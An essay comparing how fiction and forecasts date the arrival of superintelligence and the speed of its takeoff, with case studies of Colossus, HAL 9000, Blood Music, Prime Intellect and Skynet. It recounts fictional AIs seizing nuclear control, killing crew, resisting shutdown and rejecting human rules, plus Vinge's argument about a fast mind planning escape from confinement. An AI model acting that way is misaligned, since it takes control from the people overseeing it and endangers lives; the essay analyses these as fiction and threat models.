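# How fiction depicts the timescale and trajectory of superintelligence

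## Arrival date, speed of growth and outcome

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field of thought. Writers have imagined machines overtaking their makers since at least the 1860s, when the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines as possible heirs to humankind. Most of the novels, films and dated forecasts about superintelligence since then indicate, deliberately or not, when it appears, how fast it grows and what happens to people. Researchers now forecast and measure some of the same things, so the stories can be compared with the evidence, provided that the terms mean the same in both.

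"Superintelligence" is a narrower term than films about robots might suggest. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished AI at least as intelligent as an average human from AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He reserved "superintelligence" for AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He left consciousness out of the definition and measured intelligence purely by behavior, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had any inner experience.

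The replicants of Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) don't qualify as superintelligent. They are manufactured people, stronger and more agile than natural humans, and the opening text says they are at least as intelligent as the engineers who designed them. Much of the film is about whether they have feelings and memories that matter, and a viewer may well decide that they do, but that is a question about consciousness rather than intelligence. The clearest evidence about their intelligence comes when their leader, Roy Batty, asks the head of the company that made him to extend his four-year lifespan. Batty proposes biochemical remedies, and the human has already worked out why they fail. A mind that greatly exceeded the best human engineers would presumably have got further on its own.

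### From one clever machine to an explosion

The reasoning behind most stories of rapid growth comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used "ultraintelligent" for what people now call superintelligent, and the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
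2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

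flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints the paragraph, includes a remark that Chalmers leaves out: Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and thought the genre sometimes worth taking seriously. Science fiction did get there first. Chalmers points to John Campbell's short story "The Last Evolution", from 1932, as an antecedent.

The weak point is the move from one better machine to an endless series of them. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers suggests 100 times as an example of a threshold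 for superintelligence. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but the series never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point, even if it continues forever. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the hope for explosive progress would lie with specially bred humans. He considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but offered little support for this view.

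The five steps don't specify how long the explosion takes. Forty-nine generations would take about half a century at one a year, or about two days at one an hour. Estimating the speed therefore requires an assumption about the length of the design cycle. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines of human ability do the work and run on the chips they design, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, then three. The series adds up to four years, at which point speed would theoretically be infinite. Physical limits would stop the process well before that, and Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate. Chalmers's more lasting point is that this "speed explosion" and Good's intelligence explosion are logically separate, so either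 could happen without the other.

### Faster minds and better minds

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Progress would then speed up because greater minds would be driving it, and they would create still greater minds in even less time. He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that could run such trials even faster would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. Vinge described this as a point where "our old models must be discarded" and called it the Singularity, which is the best-known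 name for the idea.

Most of this is Good's runaway, but Vinge didn't think it depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He rejected Good's proviso that the machine be docile, writing that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also conceded that the runaway might never happen, in which case hardware would stop improving because people had failed to automate its design.

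The most important distinction for reading fiction is between what Vinge called "weak" and "strong" superhumanity. He drew it when arguing against confining a superintelligence. A weakly superhuman mind is human-like but faster. If a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the guards, one hour for the guards gives the prisoner about 114 years to plan an escape. A strongly superhuman mind would be a better kind of mind. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to a single human insight.

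Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence described only weak superhumanity, meaning a humanlike mind that runs faster. Whether this counts as superintelligence is debatable. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. But a physicist who could do a century of work in an hour would outdo every human rival, and the same would be true in most other fields. It seems best to treat weak superhumanity as a borderline case and to note when a story depicts nothing stronger.

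### Three entries for every story

The arrival date of a story or forecast is the year it gives for the first superintelligence, or for the first human-level machine if it mentions only that. The date gap is the arrival date minus the year of publication, which allows a novel from 1966 to be compared with a forecast from 2010. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. The outcome is the condition of humans when the story ends. It ranges from extinction to coexistence, a lasting state in which humans and superintelligence both exist and humans have lives worth living.

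Vinge supplied the usual names for takeoff speeds. In a talk in April 2005, Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff as one that lasts a few days or even a few hours, and a soft takeoff as one that lasts years. By September, Vinge (2005) had written that a hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious precursors, while people might still argue about exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended. He gave Greg Bear's "Blood Music" as an example of a hard takeoff and Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as an example of a soft one.

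That leaves a gap between four days and about a year. The online *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a "moderate takeoff" as a move from below to above human level that happens "relatively quickly", which is too vague for sorting stories. From here on, "intermediate takeoff" means one that lasts weeks or months. People have predicted takeoffs of this length. The journalist Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would educate itself to genius level within a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

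Minsky's forecast combines an early arrival with an intermediate takeoff, but other combinations are just as coherent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil paired an early arrival with slow growth. According to Chalmers, he expected human-level AI by 2030, and Vinge classifies his view as a soft takeoff. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a late and slow case, in which machines reach the average human level, some people stay ahead of them for another fifty years, and superintelligence arrives around 2190. Arrival could also be late and growth fast. If a hard takeoff has no obvious precursors, it could happen in an afternoon after three centuries of disappointing research.

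The arrival date and speed of growth may still affect each other in reality. Vinge thought software would probably prove harder than hardware, so self-aware machines would appear only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. A late arrival might then produce a faster takeoff, since the first human-level program would have computing power to spare. He also linked speed to outcome. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff, which he said in the April talk would leave time to plan and build goodwill with the new minds, but he found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one. These causal claims may be right, but a reader who defines a hard takeoff as disastrous cannot test them.

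### *Colossus: The Forbin Project*

In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), adapted from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the United States hands its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a sealed computer designed by Charles Forbin. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. The two machines merge and use the missiles to take over the world. In 1962, I. J. Good had suggested that if the first two such machines were American and Russian, they would presumably decide to join into one, and he welcomed this as "a possible route to world government".

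| Entry | Coding | What the film states | What the viewer must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | 1970 to 1980, a date gap of 0 to 10 years | No year in the synopsis or transcribed dialogue | The year, from the setting and a working title |
| Takeoff | Hard | Multiplication to calculus in under an hour; new physics within hours | The starting level, the total time and the cause |
| Outcome | Humans alive under machine rule | Colossus controls the missiles and kills people who resist | Whether its rule lasts, and what life under it is like |

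The arrival date is the least certain entry. The film's cars and aircraft are from 1970, but TCM's page on *The Forbin Project* lists *Colossus 1980* as a working title, which suggests the studio once had that year in mind. Jones's novel implies the 1990s, since it places the Tunguska explosion of 1908 about ninety years in the past. The film-makers therefore seem to have moved the arrival at least ten years earlier. They left the takeover much as it was, which shows that an author can change the date without changing the speed.

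Fehlinger (2001), in *Colossus and the Singularity*, transcribed much of the film's dialogue for a mailing list, including figures for the speed of the takeoff. At the public launch, Forbin declares that Colossus is incapable of creative thought. Soon afterwards, a diagnostic program that should need more than 1,100 seconds of processor time finishes in 6.45, and Forbin reports that computing power has grown about 200-fold. Once the link to Guardian opens, the transmission goes from the multiplication table to calculus in less than an hour. One scientist says, "It's like five years at Cal Tech in fifteen seconds!", or about ten million times human speed. After a few hours with the printout, Forbin's team has a new statement about gravitation. Polster and Ross transcribe the scene with the same times in *Colossus*, a page on their website about mathematics in films.

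Colossus's progression from multiplication to calculus in an hour is weaker evidence of rapid growth than it seems. Colossus starts with multiplication to find common ground with Guardian, and Forbin jokes that it is sending the Russian machine back to school. The hour therefore measures the pace of a lesson, and Colossus may already have known calculus. The faster diagnostic run and the mathematics at the end of the printout, which one of the scientists calls "beyond the knowledge of any human being", are better signs of growth. The film doesn't specify how long after switch-on Colossus produces that mathematics, but a flight to California, a half-hour standoff and a round of meetings suggest a few days at most, which would probably fit within Vinge's 100 hours.

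The cause of the growth also has to be inferred. Fehlinger reasons that Colossus can't yet alter its own hardware and so must be rewriting its software, which would make this a case of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves AI. Forbin instead says his team built it "even better than we thought". If he is right, Colossus may have been far above human level from the start, and there was hardly any takeoff to time. The 200-fold gain is evidence against this, as is his own admission that the part of the machine that simulates human learning is not behaving as expected. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) also reads the film as showing growth, with a human-level AI "exploding to ASI [artificial superintelligence] on the way". "Hard" is the best coding, though Forbin's explanation leaves some doubt.

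Near the end of the film, Colossus prints the design for a huge new system on the island of Crete, to be ready in five and a half years. This is the film's clearest instance of Good's central step, a machine designing a better machine, and construction sets the pace. A viewer who considered Colossus superintelligent only once the Crete plant opened would have to classify the same film as a soft takeoff.

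The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* ends before anyone could know whether the merged machines will stay in charge. In its closing speech to the world, which TCM reproduces, Colossus offers people a choice between obedience and death, and promises an end to famine, overpopulation and disease. "We can coexist, but only on my terms," it tells them. Forbin answers that he will never accept this.

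Critics disagree about whether humans would really "coexist" with Colossus, to use its word. Fehlinger finds its promises believable and expects people to come to accept it. Sci-fi Interfaces complains that the film presents Colossus as just another brutal dictator, with no acknowledgement that its plan is working, since war has ended. Both extrapolate from a speech by Colossus itself. The film shows a run of executions and nuclear explosions, and when Forbin tells Colossus that it still needs people, it replies that it needs some of their skills and that "this position may change". Humans have survived at the end of the film, but Colossus has only promised them lives worth living, so the film doesn't yet qualify as a story of coexistence.

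## When superintelligence arrives in fiction and in forecasts

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* doesn't state its year, but many other works do, or give enough clues to work it out. The ten well-known titles below are hand-picked, so they show how widely the dates vary but not how common any date is. "By" means the machine is already running when the story begins, so the date gap is an upper limit.

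| Work | Published | Arrival date | Date gap in years | Is the machine superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Question", story by Isaac Asimov | 1956 | By 2061 | At most 105 | Multivac: doubtful in 2061, though its distant successors are |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, novel by Robert Heinlein | 1966 | By 2075 | At most 109 | Mike: doubtful |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey*, film by Stanley Kubrick | 1968 | 1992 | 24 | HAL 9000: no |
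| *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, film | 1970 | 1970–1980 | 0–10 | Colossus: probably |
| "Golem XIV", fictional lectures by Stanisław Lem | 1973 | 2020s | 47–56 | Golem XIV: yes |
| *Marooned in Realtime*, novel by Vernor Vinge | 1986 | 23rd century | 215–314 | Unknown, since Vinge never shows what happened |
| *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, film by James Cameron | 1991 | 1997 | 6 | Skynet: doubtful |
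| *The Matrix*, film by the Wachowskis | 1999 | Early 21st century | About 2–30 | The machines: doubtful |
| *I, Robot*, film by Alex Proyas | 2004 | By 2035 | At most 31 | VIKI: doubtful |
| *Accelerando*, novel by Charles Stross | 2005 | About 2038–2048 | 33–43 | The later minds: yes |

Stross never gives a year for the Singularity in *Accelerando*. The narrator addresses readers from the eighth decade of the century, one gigasecond (about 32 years) after the event, which suggests a date in the 2040s. The narrator then admits that nobody is quite sure when it happened, or whether it did. Vinge expected a soft takeoff to lead to this kind of argument.

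In Asimov's "The Last Question", two drunk technicians first ask the computer Multivac in 2061 whether people can ever reverse the running down of the universe. By then Multivac has been plotting the courses of spaceships for decades. In "Franchise", published a year earlier, Multivac decides the American presidential election of 2008. Asimov reused the name without keeping to one chronology, so Multivac has no single arrival date.

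Few of these machines are clearly superintelligent. Skynet loses its long war against human soldiers, and a detective with a couple of allies destroys VIKI. That is probably a side effect of writers wanting people to win, since audiences won't believe that a hero outwits a machine unless a person could plausibly do it.

All five films have gaps of about thirty years or less, and all the longer gaps are in printed works. With ten titles, this could easily be chance. But a plausible reason is that a writer can skip a million years in a sentence, while a film needs recognizable sets and characters who live through the whole story.

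### HAL 9000

HAL probably doesn't count as a superintelligence, but the film gives it an exact starting date. HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery One* on a flight to Jupiter, and while the astronaut David Bowman is disconnecting it, it says it became operational in Urbana, Illinois, on January 12, 1992. Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick and wrote the novel alongside the film, put the same event in 1997. He may have thought a nine-year-old computer was an odd choice for such an ambitious flight. Both works came out in 1968, so the film set HAL's start 24 years ahead and the novel set it 29 years ahead.

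A television interviewer in the film introduces HAL as a machine that can reproduce, or at least mimic, most of the activities of the human brain, with far greater speed and reliability. HAL beats the astronaut Frank Poole at chess and reads the astronauts' lips through a window. These abilities amount at most to what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. HAL also makes mistakes. It predicts a fault in an antenna unit that turns out to be sound, and after killing Poole and the three hibernating crew members, it fails to keep out Bowman, who gets back in through an emergency airlock without a helmet. HAL never improves itself or designs another machine. The film therefore dates the arrival of a roughly human-level machine to 1992, and no takeoff follows.

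HAL's 1992 date was in keeping with expert opinion. Kubrick consulted both Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good had judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the 20th century. Such a machine would be much more capable than HAL. Minsky reportedly predicted in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence before 1980. Kubrick's date was wrong, but it was cautious compared with these forecasts.

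### What thousands of films have in common

Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* uses a much larger sample than this one. It relies on a model trained to identify AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia summaries of films and classify them as friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films this decade, after one rise in the 1980s and another that began in the 2010s. It is a villain about half the time, a share that has stayed constant for seventy years. The article also cites an old computer science joke that breakthroughs in AI are always 20 years away. In films, self-aware AI is usually either imminent or part of a far-off future, and rarely a couple of decades away.

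Most of these characters are not superintelligent, because the category includes any robot or sentient assistant, such as WALL-E. The author also turns the even split into a half-joking 50 percent chance that AI "will seek our annihilation". That doesn't follow even for AI in films, since a villain may want money, freedom or obedience instead, and a machine that isn't a villain may still not be friendly.

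Because a model did the coding, the results depend on how well it read the summaries, and the article gives no error rate. It is probably easy to tell from a plot summary whether the AI is friend or foe. Dates are harder, because a summary often gives the year in which the story is set but not the year in which the AI arrived. Most of *The Matrix*, for example, happens around 2199, but the rebel leader Morpheus places the birth of AI early in the 21st century. A coder who mistook the setting for the arrival date would classify a near-term story as a distant-future one. Such mistakes could account for some of the very distant dates.

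The Pudding's *Who killed the world?* covers science fiction in general. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyze the 200 science fiction films and television shows with the most IMDb votes from each decade since the 1950s. Most of the 1950s titles are set in the audience's own present. Future settings have become steadily more common since then, usually in the near future, as in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an AI.

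The author tried several prompts on GPT-4o and on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and compared samples of the output with IMDb's plot synopses. The author judged GPT-4o partly by whether it answered much as they would have, so the results are close to one person's reading, applied by a machine to about 1,600 titles. Ranking by votes is another weakness, because IMDb's users are people of the internet age and the 1950s films they have seen may not be typical of that decade. Neither problem seems likely to have produced a trend this long, but the trend is in settings, and most of the titles have nothing to do with superintelligence.

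Vinge's 1993 essay describes a shift in the opposite direction from the one in The Pudding's sample, where titles moved from the present into the near future. Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to get the technology right, could once place superhuman fantasies millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable "soon". Both shifts could have happened, and neither is good evidence for the other.

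### Predictions that stay twenty years away

In 1993, Vinge forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 12 to 37 years, between 2005 and 2030. Four years of that window remain. He gave specific years so that readers could check the forecast, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims about the next thirty years for thirty years. Vinge based his forecast on the trend in computer hardware, but opinions differed widely on how far hardware had to go. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away, while a minority suspected that the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

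Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested something close to the twenty-year joke in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, a range that includes HAL's 24 years. The experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. A gap of that size is convenient for forecasters because the event is close enough to interest people but far enough away that they may have forgotten the prediction by the time it fails. Some forecasters may still have had good reasons, but if the gap stays near twenty years in every decade, most of them can't have been responding to much that was happening in AI.

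Surveys of researchers should be less vulnerable to this, because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a prediction. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish on AI, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median date for a 50 percent chance of this moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

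The estimates had hardly changed before that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 2060 from a survey in late 2019, and recalculated the result of a 2016 survey as 2058. The 2019 survey used a looser definition, which required machines only to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median date was therefore 42 years away in the 2016 survey, 41 in 2019, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Researchers' estimates entered Armstrong and Sotala's range only after ChatGPT appeared. That looks like a reaction to evidence, though it may have been too large or too small.

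The wording of a question can shift forecasts as much as ChatGPT did. Researchers can ask in what year a machine will have a 50 percent chance of existing, or how likely it is to exist by a given year. Zhang and colleagues found that people asked for a year gave timelines 57 percent shorter than people asked for a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, puts the effect of wording at ten to fifteen years. AI Impacts used both forms, so wording probably doesn't explain the shift between its two surveys, but it does make the 2047 estimate too uncertain to treat as accurate to within a decade.

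AI Impacts also asked when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, objects that an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. The review suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully. Careless answers seem the likelier explanation, because the definition covers only whether people *could* build such machines, not whether the machines would take every job. Carelessness would also make the 2047 date less reliable.

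### The forecasts of 2026

Most newer forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

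The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, or strictly that most of the panel agrees by then that it has. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is below one half, and their overall median is nearer the late 2050s. (This is rough, because each figure is a median across different people.)

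Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. In the second half of 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with the middle 50% of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Barnett (2020) posed the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The median was fifty years away in 2020, according to a review by 80,000 Hours, and by October 2025 it was October 2033. The review also criticizes the question's definition of general AI, which includes robotic abilities that remote office work doesn't need but leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. A machine could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

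Metaculus is unusual in having a separate estimate for superintelligence, which it puts at about 28 months after the first "weakly general" AI. Forecasters expect the weakly general system in September 2027. Taken together, these estimates would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI system. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. The robotics requirement in the general AI question may also make its date later. Still, the figures are inconsistent, which matters when one of them is quoted as the crowd's view.

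The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median prediction of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" among people who entered its survey for 2025. This term has the same initials as the AI Impacts term but requires only that AI be better than humans at every *cognitive* task. People who choose to enter such a survey are also likely to be more excited about AI than the average researcher.

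Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. They expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second AI comes closest to a superintelligence, although being better than the best experts is a lower bar than greatly exceeding them.

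| Forecast | Made in | Machine | Date | Date gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Does every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Better at every cognitive task | 2030 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | Outperforms professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
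| Metaculus | 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2030 | 4 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | About 1 |

Different definitions account for only part of the spread. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who used the same definition as Metaculus. In 2022, one group gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, the other, a team called Samotsvety with more interest in AI, gave about a 28 percent chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts probably does not explain the entire eighteen-year difference.

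Recent AI progress supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that nearly every group had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate, while the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel showed the same bias. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

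Faster progress on software doesn't show when machines will surpass people at everything else. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the new evidence behind Lifland and colleagues' forecast concerns only the automation of AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might still lack data from other fields, and collecting it could take a long time however good the researcher is. This seems the strongest reason to expect superintelligence later than 2027. It is a weaker argument for 2050, because the delay would have to last more than two decades while very capable machines worked to remove it.

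### Why the dates are hard to compare

Novelists and screenwriters need a date for superintelligence that makes the plot work, whereas forecasters are supposed to choose the date that the evidence supports. In *Terminator 2*, the war starts in 1997, early enough in John Connor's life for the boy on screen to grow up to lead the human resistance. Once 1997 had passed without a war, the series needed a new date, and *Terminator Genisys* (2015) moved Skynet's arrival to October 2017. This kept the threat close for a new audience, who didn't have to believe that Skynet was two years away.

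Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* places the Singularity in the 23rd century, but seven years later his essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" gave a range of 2005 to 2030. The plot explains this difference more simply than a two-century shift in Vinge's expectations would. The novel's survivors missed the Singularity because they were in stasis, and they come from different stages of an advanced human civilization, which needed time to develop before everyone else vanished.

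The machines differ too. HAL's date gap in the film is 24 years, which matches the gaps in the 2023 survey and the 2026 expert panel only by coincidence. HAL can't do every task better and more cheaply than a human worker, and nobody in the film suggests that it could. A fair comparison would use the date when forecasters expected a talking computer that could run a spaceship and beat an astronaut at chess, presumably a much earlier one.

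Even when a story and a forecast concern the same kind of machine, the story's single date has to be compared with a range of dates. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, so a novel in which it arrives that year would not contradict them. A forecast's median is usually later than its single most likely year, because AI can't arrive before today but could be centuries late, and this makes stories look early. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the year they thought most likely in their scenario *AI 2027*, although their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the story is best thought of as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. It would be fairer to judge a story's date by the probability forecasters gave to arrival by then than by its distance from their median.

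Forecasts also allow that superintelligence may never arrive, or at least not this century. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20 percent chance that most of the panel would not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In fiction about superintelligence, it nearly always arrives, because a novel about a hundred years of failed attempts to build it would need another source of drama.

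## Stories in which machines outgrow humans within hours or weeks

In September 2005, Vinge listed three kinds of story that would suit a hard takeoff: the side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing coup (perhaps an accidental one) and the climax of a military arms race. He thought there were "probably few you'd want to be a piece of". He had used the first kind for the Blight, the hostile power that researchers wake in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). Greg Bear's "Blood Music" also begins with an experiment, Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* begins with a publicity project, and *Terminator 2* begins with a weapons system. In all three, the machine or organism seems to outgrow people almost at once, but the length of the takeoff depends heavily on which event the reader counts as its start.

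### "Blood Music"

Vinge's own example of a hard takeoff is "Blood Music", a 1983 short story expanded into a novel in 1985, which features intelligent cells rather than a thinking computer. Vergil Ulam, a researcher at a biotechnology company, alters some of his own white blood cells so that they can store information and learn. When the company orders him to destroy them, he smuggles them out by injecting them into his bloodstream. The cells start far below human intelligence, and the superintelligence that eventually emerges belongs to huge numbers of them working together.

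Living cells make Good's intelligence explosion easier to imagine in one respect, because they build their own successors without factories or engineers. Activated white blood cells can divide two or three times a day. At two divisions a day, the 49 generations that Chalmers's example needs for a hundredfold gain would take about 25 days. The story's one very large assumption is that the cells can redesign themselves, since nothing in biology suggests that a cell would become 10 percent more intelligent each time it divided.

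At first Ulam's health improves, and he no longer needs glasses. His friend Edward Milligan, a doctor, examines him and discovers that something is rebuilding Ulam's body from the inside. By the time Milligan understands what the cells are and kills Ulam, he is already infected with them.

Ulam's transformation takes weeks, which would make this an intermediate takeoff. Milligan and his wife change within days, because the cells have already learned how to remake a person. Only this last stage could fit into Vinge's 100 hours. The story comes closer to meeting his other condition, that a hard takeoff has no obvious precursors. There are warning signs, but one is a sudden improvement in Ulam's eyesight, which gives him little reason to call the authorities.

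In the novel, the cells go on to absorb most of the people in North America. They finally reach a limit when so many minds are observing matter so closely that they begin to disturb the laws of physics.

### *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a machine gains control of physical law early in its growth. Williams wrote the novel in 1994 and put it online in 2002, but set the transformation in the past, in about 1988.

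Lawrence, a programmer, has spent years building a series of talking computers. A chip company called ChipTec spends $126 million on the next one, partly for the publicity. Its ten million processors communicate through the Correlation Effect, a fictional quirk of quantum mechanics that carries signals faster than light. Prime Intellect spends a month or so appearing on television, and Lawrence tells the company that it will be noticeably more intelligent than an average person within another month or two. Everything that follows happens in what seems to be a single afternoon:

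1. Lawrence shows Prime Intellect some secret test data on the Correlation Effect. In less than a minute it works out a new theory of physics, which allows it to move and rearrange matter at a distance.
2. It lifts a briefcase off a table and teleports a military adviser to another building.
3. It scans a nearby hospital, where a 106-year-old woman is dying of a morphine overdose. Lawrence has built in Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so Prime Intellect has to help her. It removes the morphine molecule by molecule, which takes three minutes.
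4. It can't keep her alive and study medicine at the same time. It therefore copies its own circuits into a discarded silicon crystal, which takes nearly 15 minutes, plus five for checks. The crystal is almost ten times as powerful as the original machine.
5. With the extra power, it reads a medical encyclopedia and replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, which disarms the world's nuclear weapons.

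Prime Intellect's largest gain in power comes first, before it has improved itself at all. Williams calls even the crystal an extension built on the same principles, so Good's intelligence explosion has barely begun. Lawrence could have achieved the same result with another hundred million processors, but ChipTec would have needed almost seven years to make them at its peak output of 40,000 a day, while Prime Intellect needs 20 minutes. Most of the novel's speed comes from using new physics to remove manufacturing delays, like the five and a half years that Colossus expects to wait for its new plant.

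Prime Intellect may also have been superintelligent for weeks by then. Nobody had given it a problem hard enough to find out, and even Lawrence didn't know how intelligent it was. A reader who measures the takeoff from when he switched it on would get a month or more, and people would then have spent much of that afternoon discovering what they had already built.

People notice within seconds because a briefcase is floating in front of them, but they can do little about it. Lawrence gets Prime Intellect to accept rules against altering people without their permission and against reading their minds. It rejects a third rule, against manipulating a person's surroundings without permission, because the rule would stop it from saving the patient. Lawrence could still try the circuit breakers in the basement, but he can't bring himself to kill something he spent his life creating. When the military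 orders a nuclear strike on the site, the bombs no longer work.

In his notes on the novel's technical background, Williams says his 1982 outline allowed "a couple of thousand years" between the first faster-than-light signals and control of the universe, but in 1994 he "compressed things a bit". The physics was the same in both versions, so he chose the faster pace for the story and not because the premise required it. The premise is itself generous, since it assumes that the universe is a big computer that a clever enough program can hack. Williams also says he doesn't find the novel's account of AI development very realistic.

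### Skynet's 25 days

*Terminator 2* (1991) has the most exact timetable of the three. A Terminator, a robot sent from the future to protect the young John Connor, recites it. Within a few months, an engineer named Miles Dyson will invent a revolutionary microprocessor. Within three years, his employer, Cyberdyne, will be the largest supplier of military computer systems, and its computers will fly stealth bombers with no crew and a perfect record. After a funding bill passes, Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and takes over strategic defense from humans. It "begins to learn at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on August 29. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

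The two dates are 25 days, or about 600 hours, apart. The exact figure could be anywhere from 578 to 602 hours, because the Terminator gives no time of day for August 4. That is about six times Vinge's limit, so the best-known fast takeoff in film counts as intermediate.

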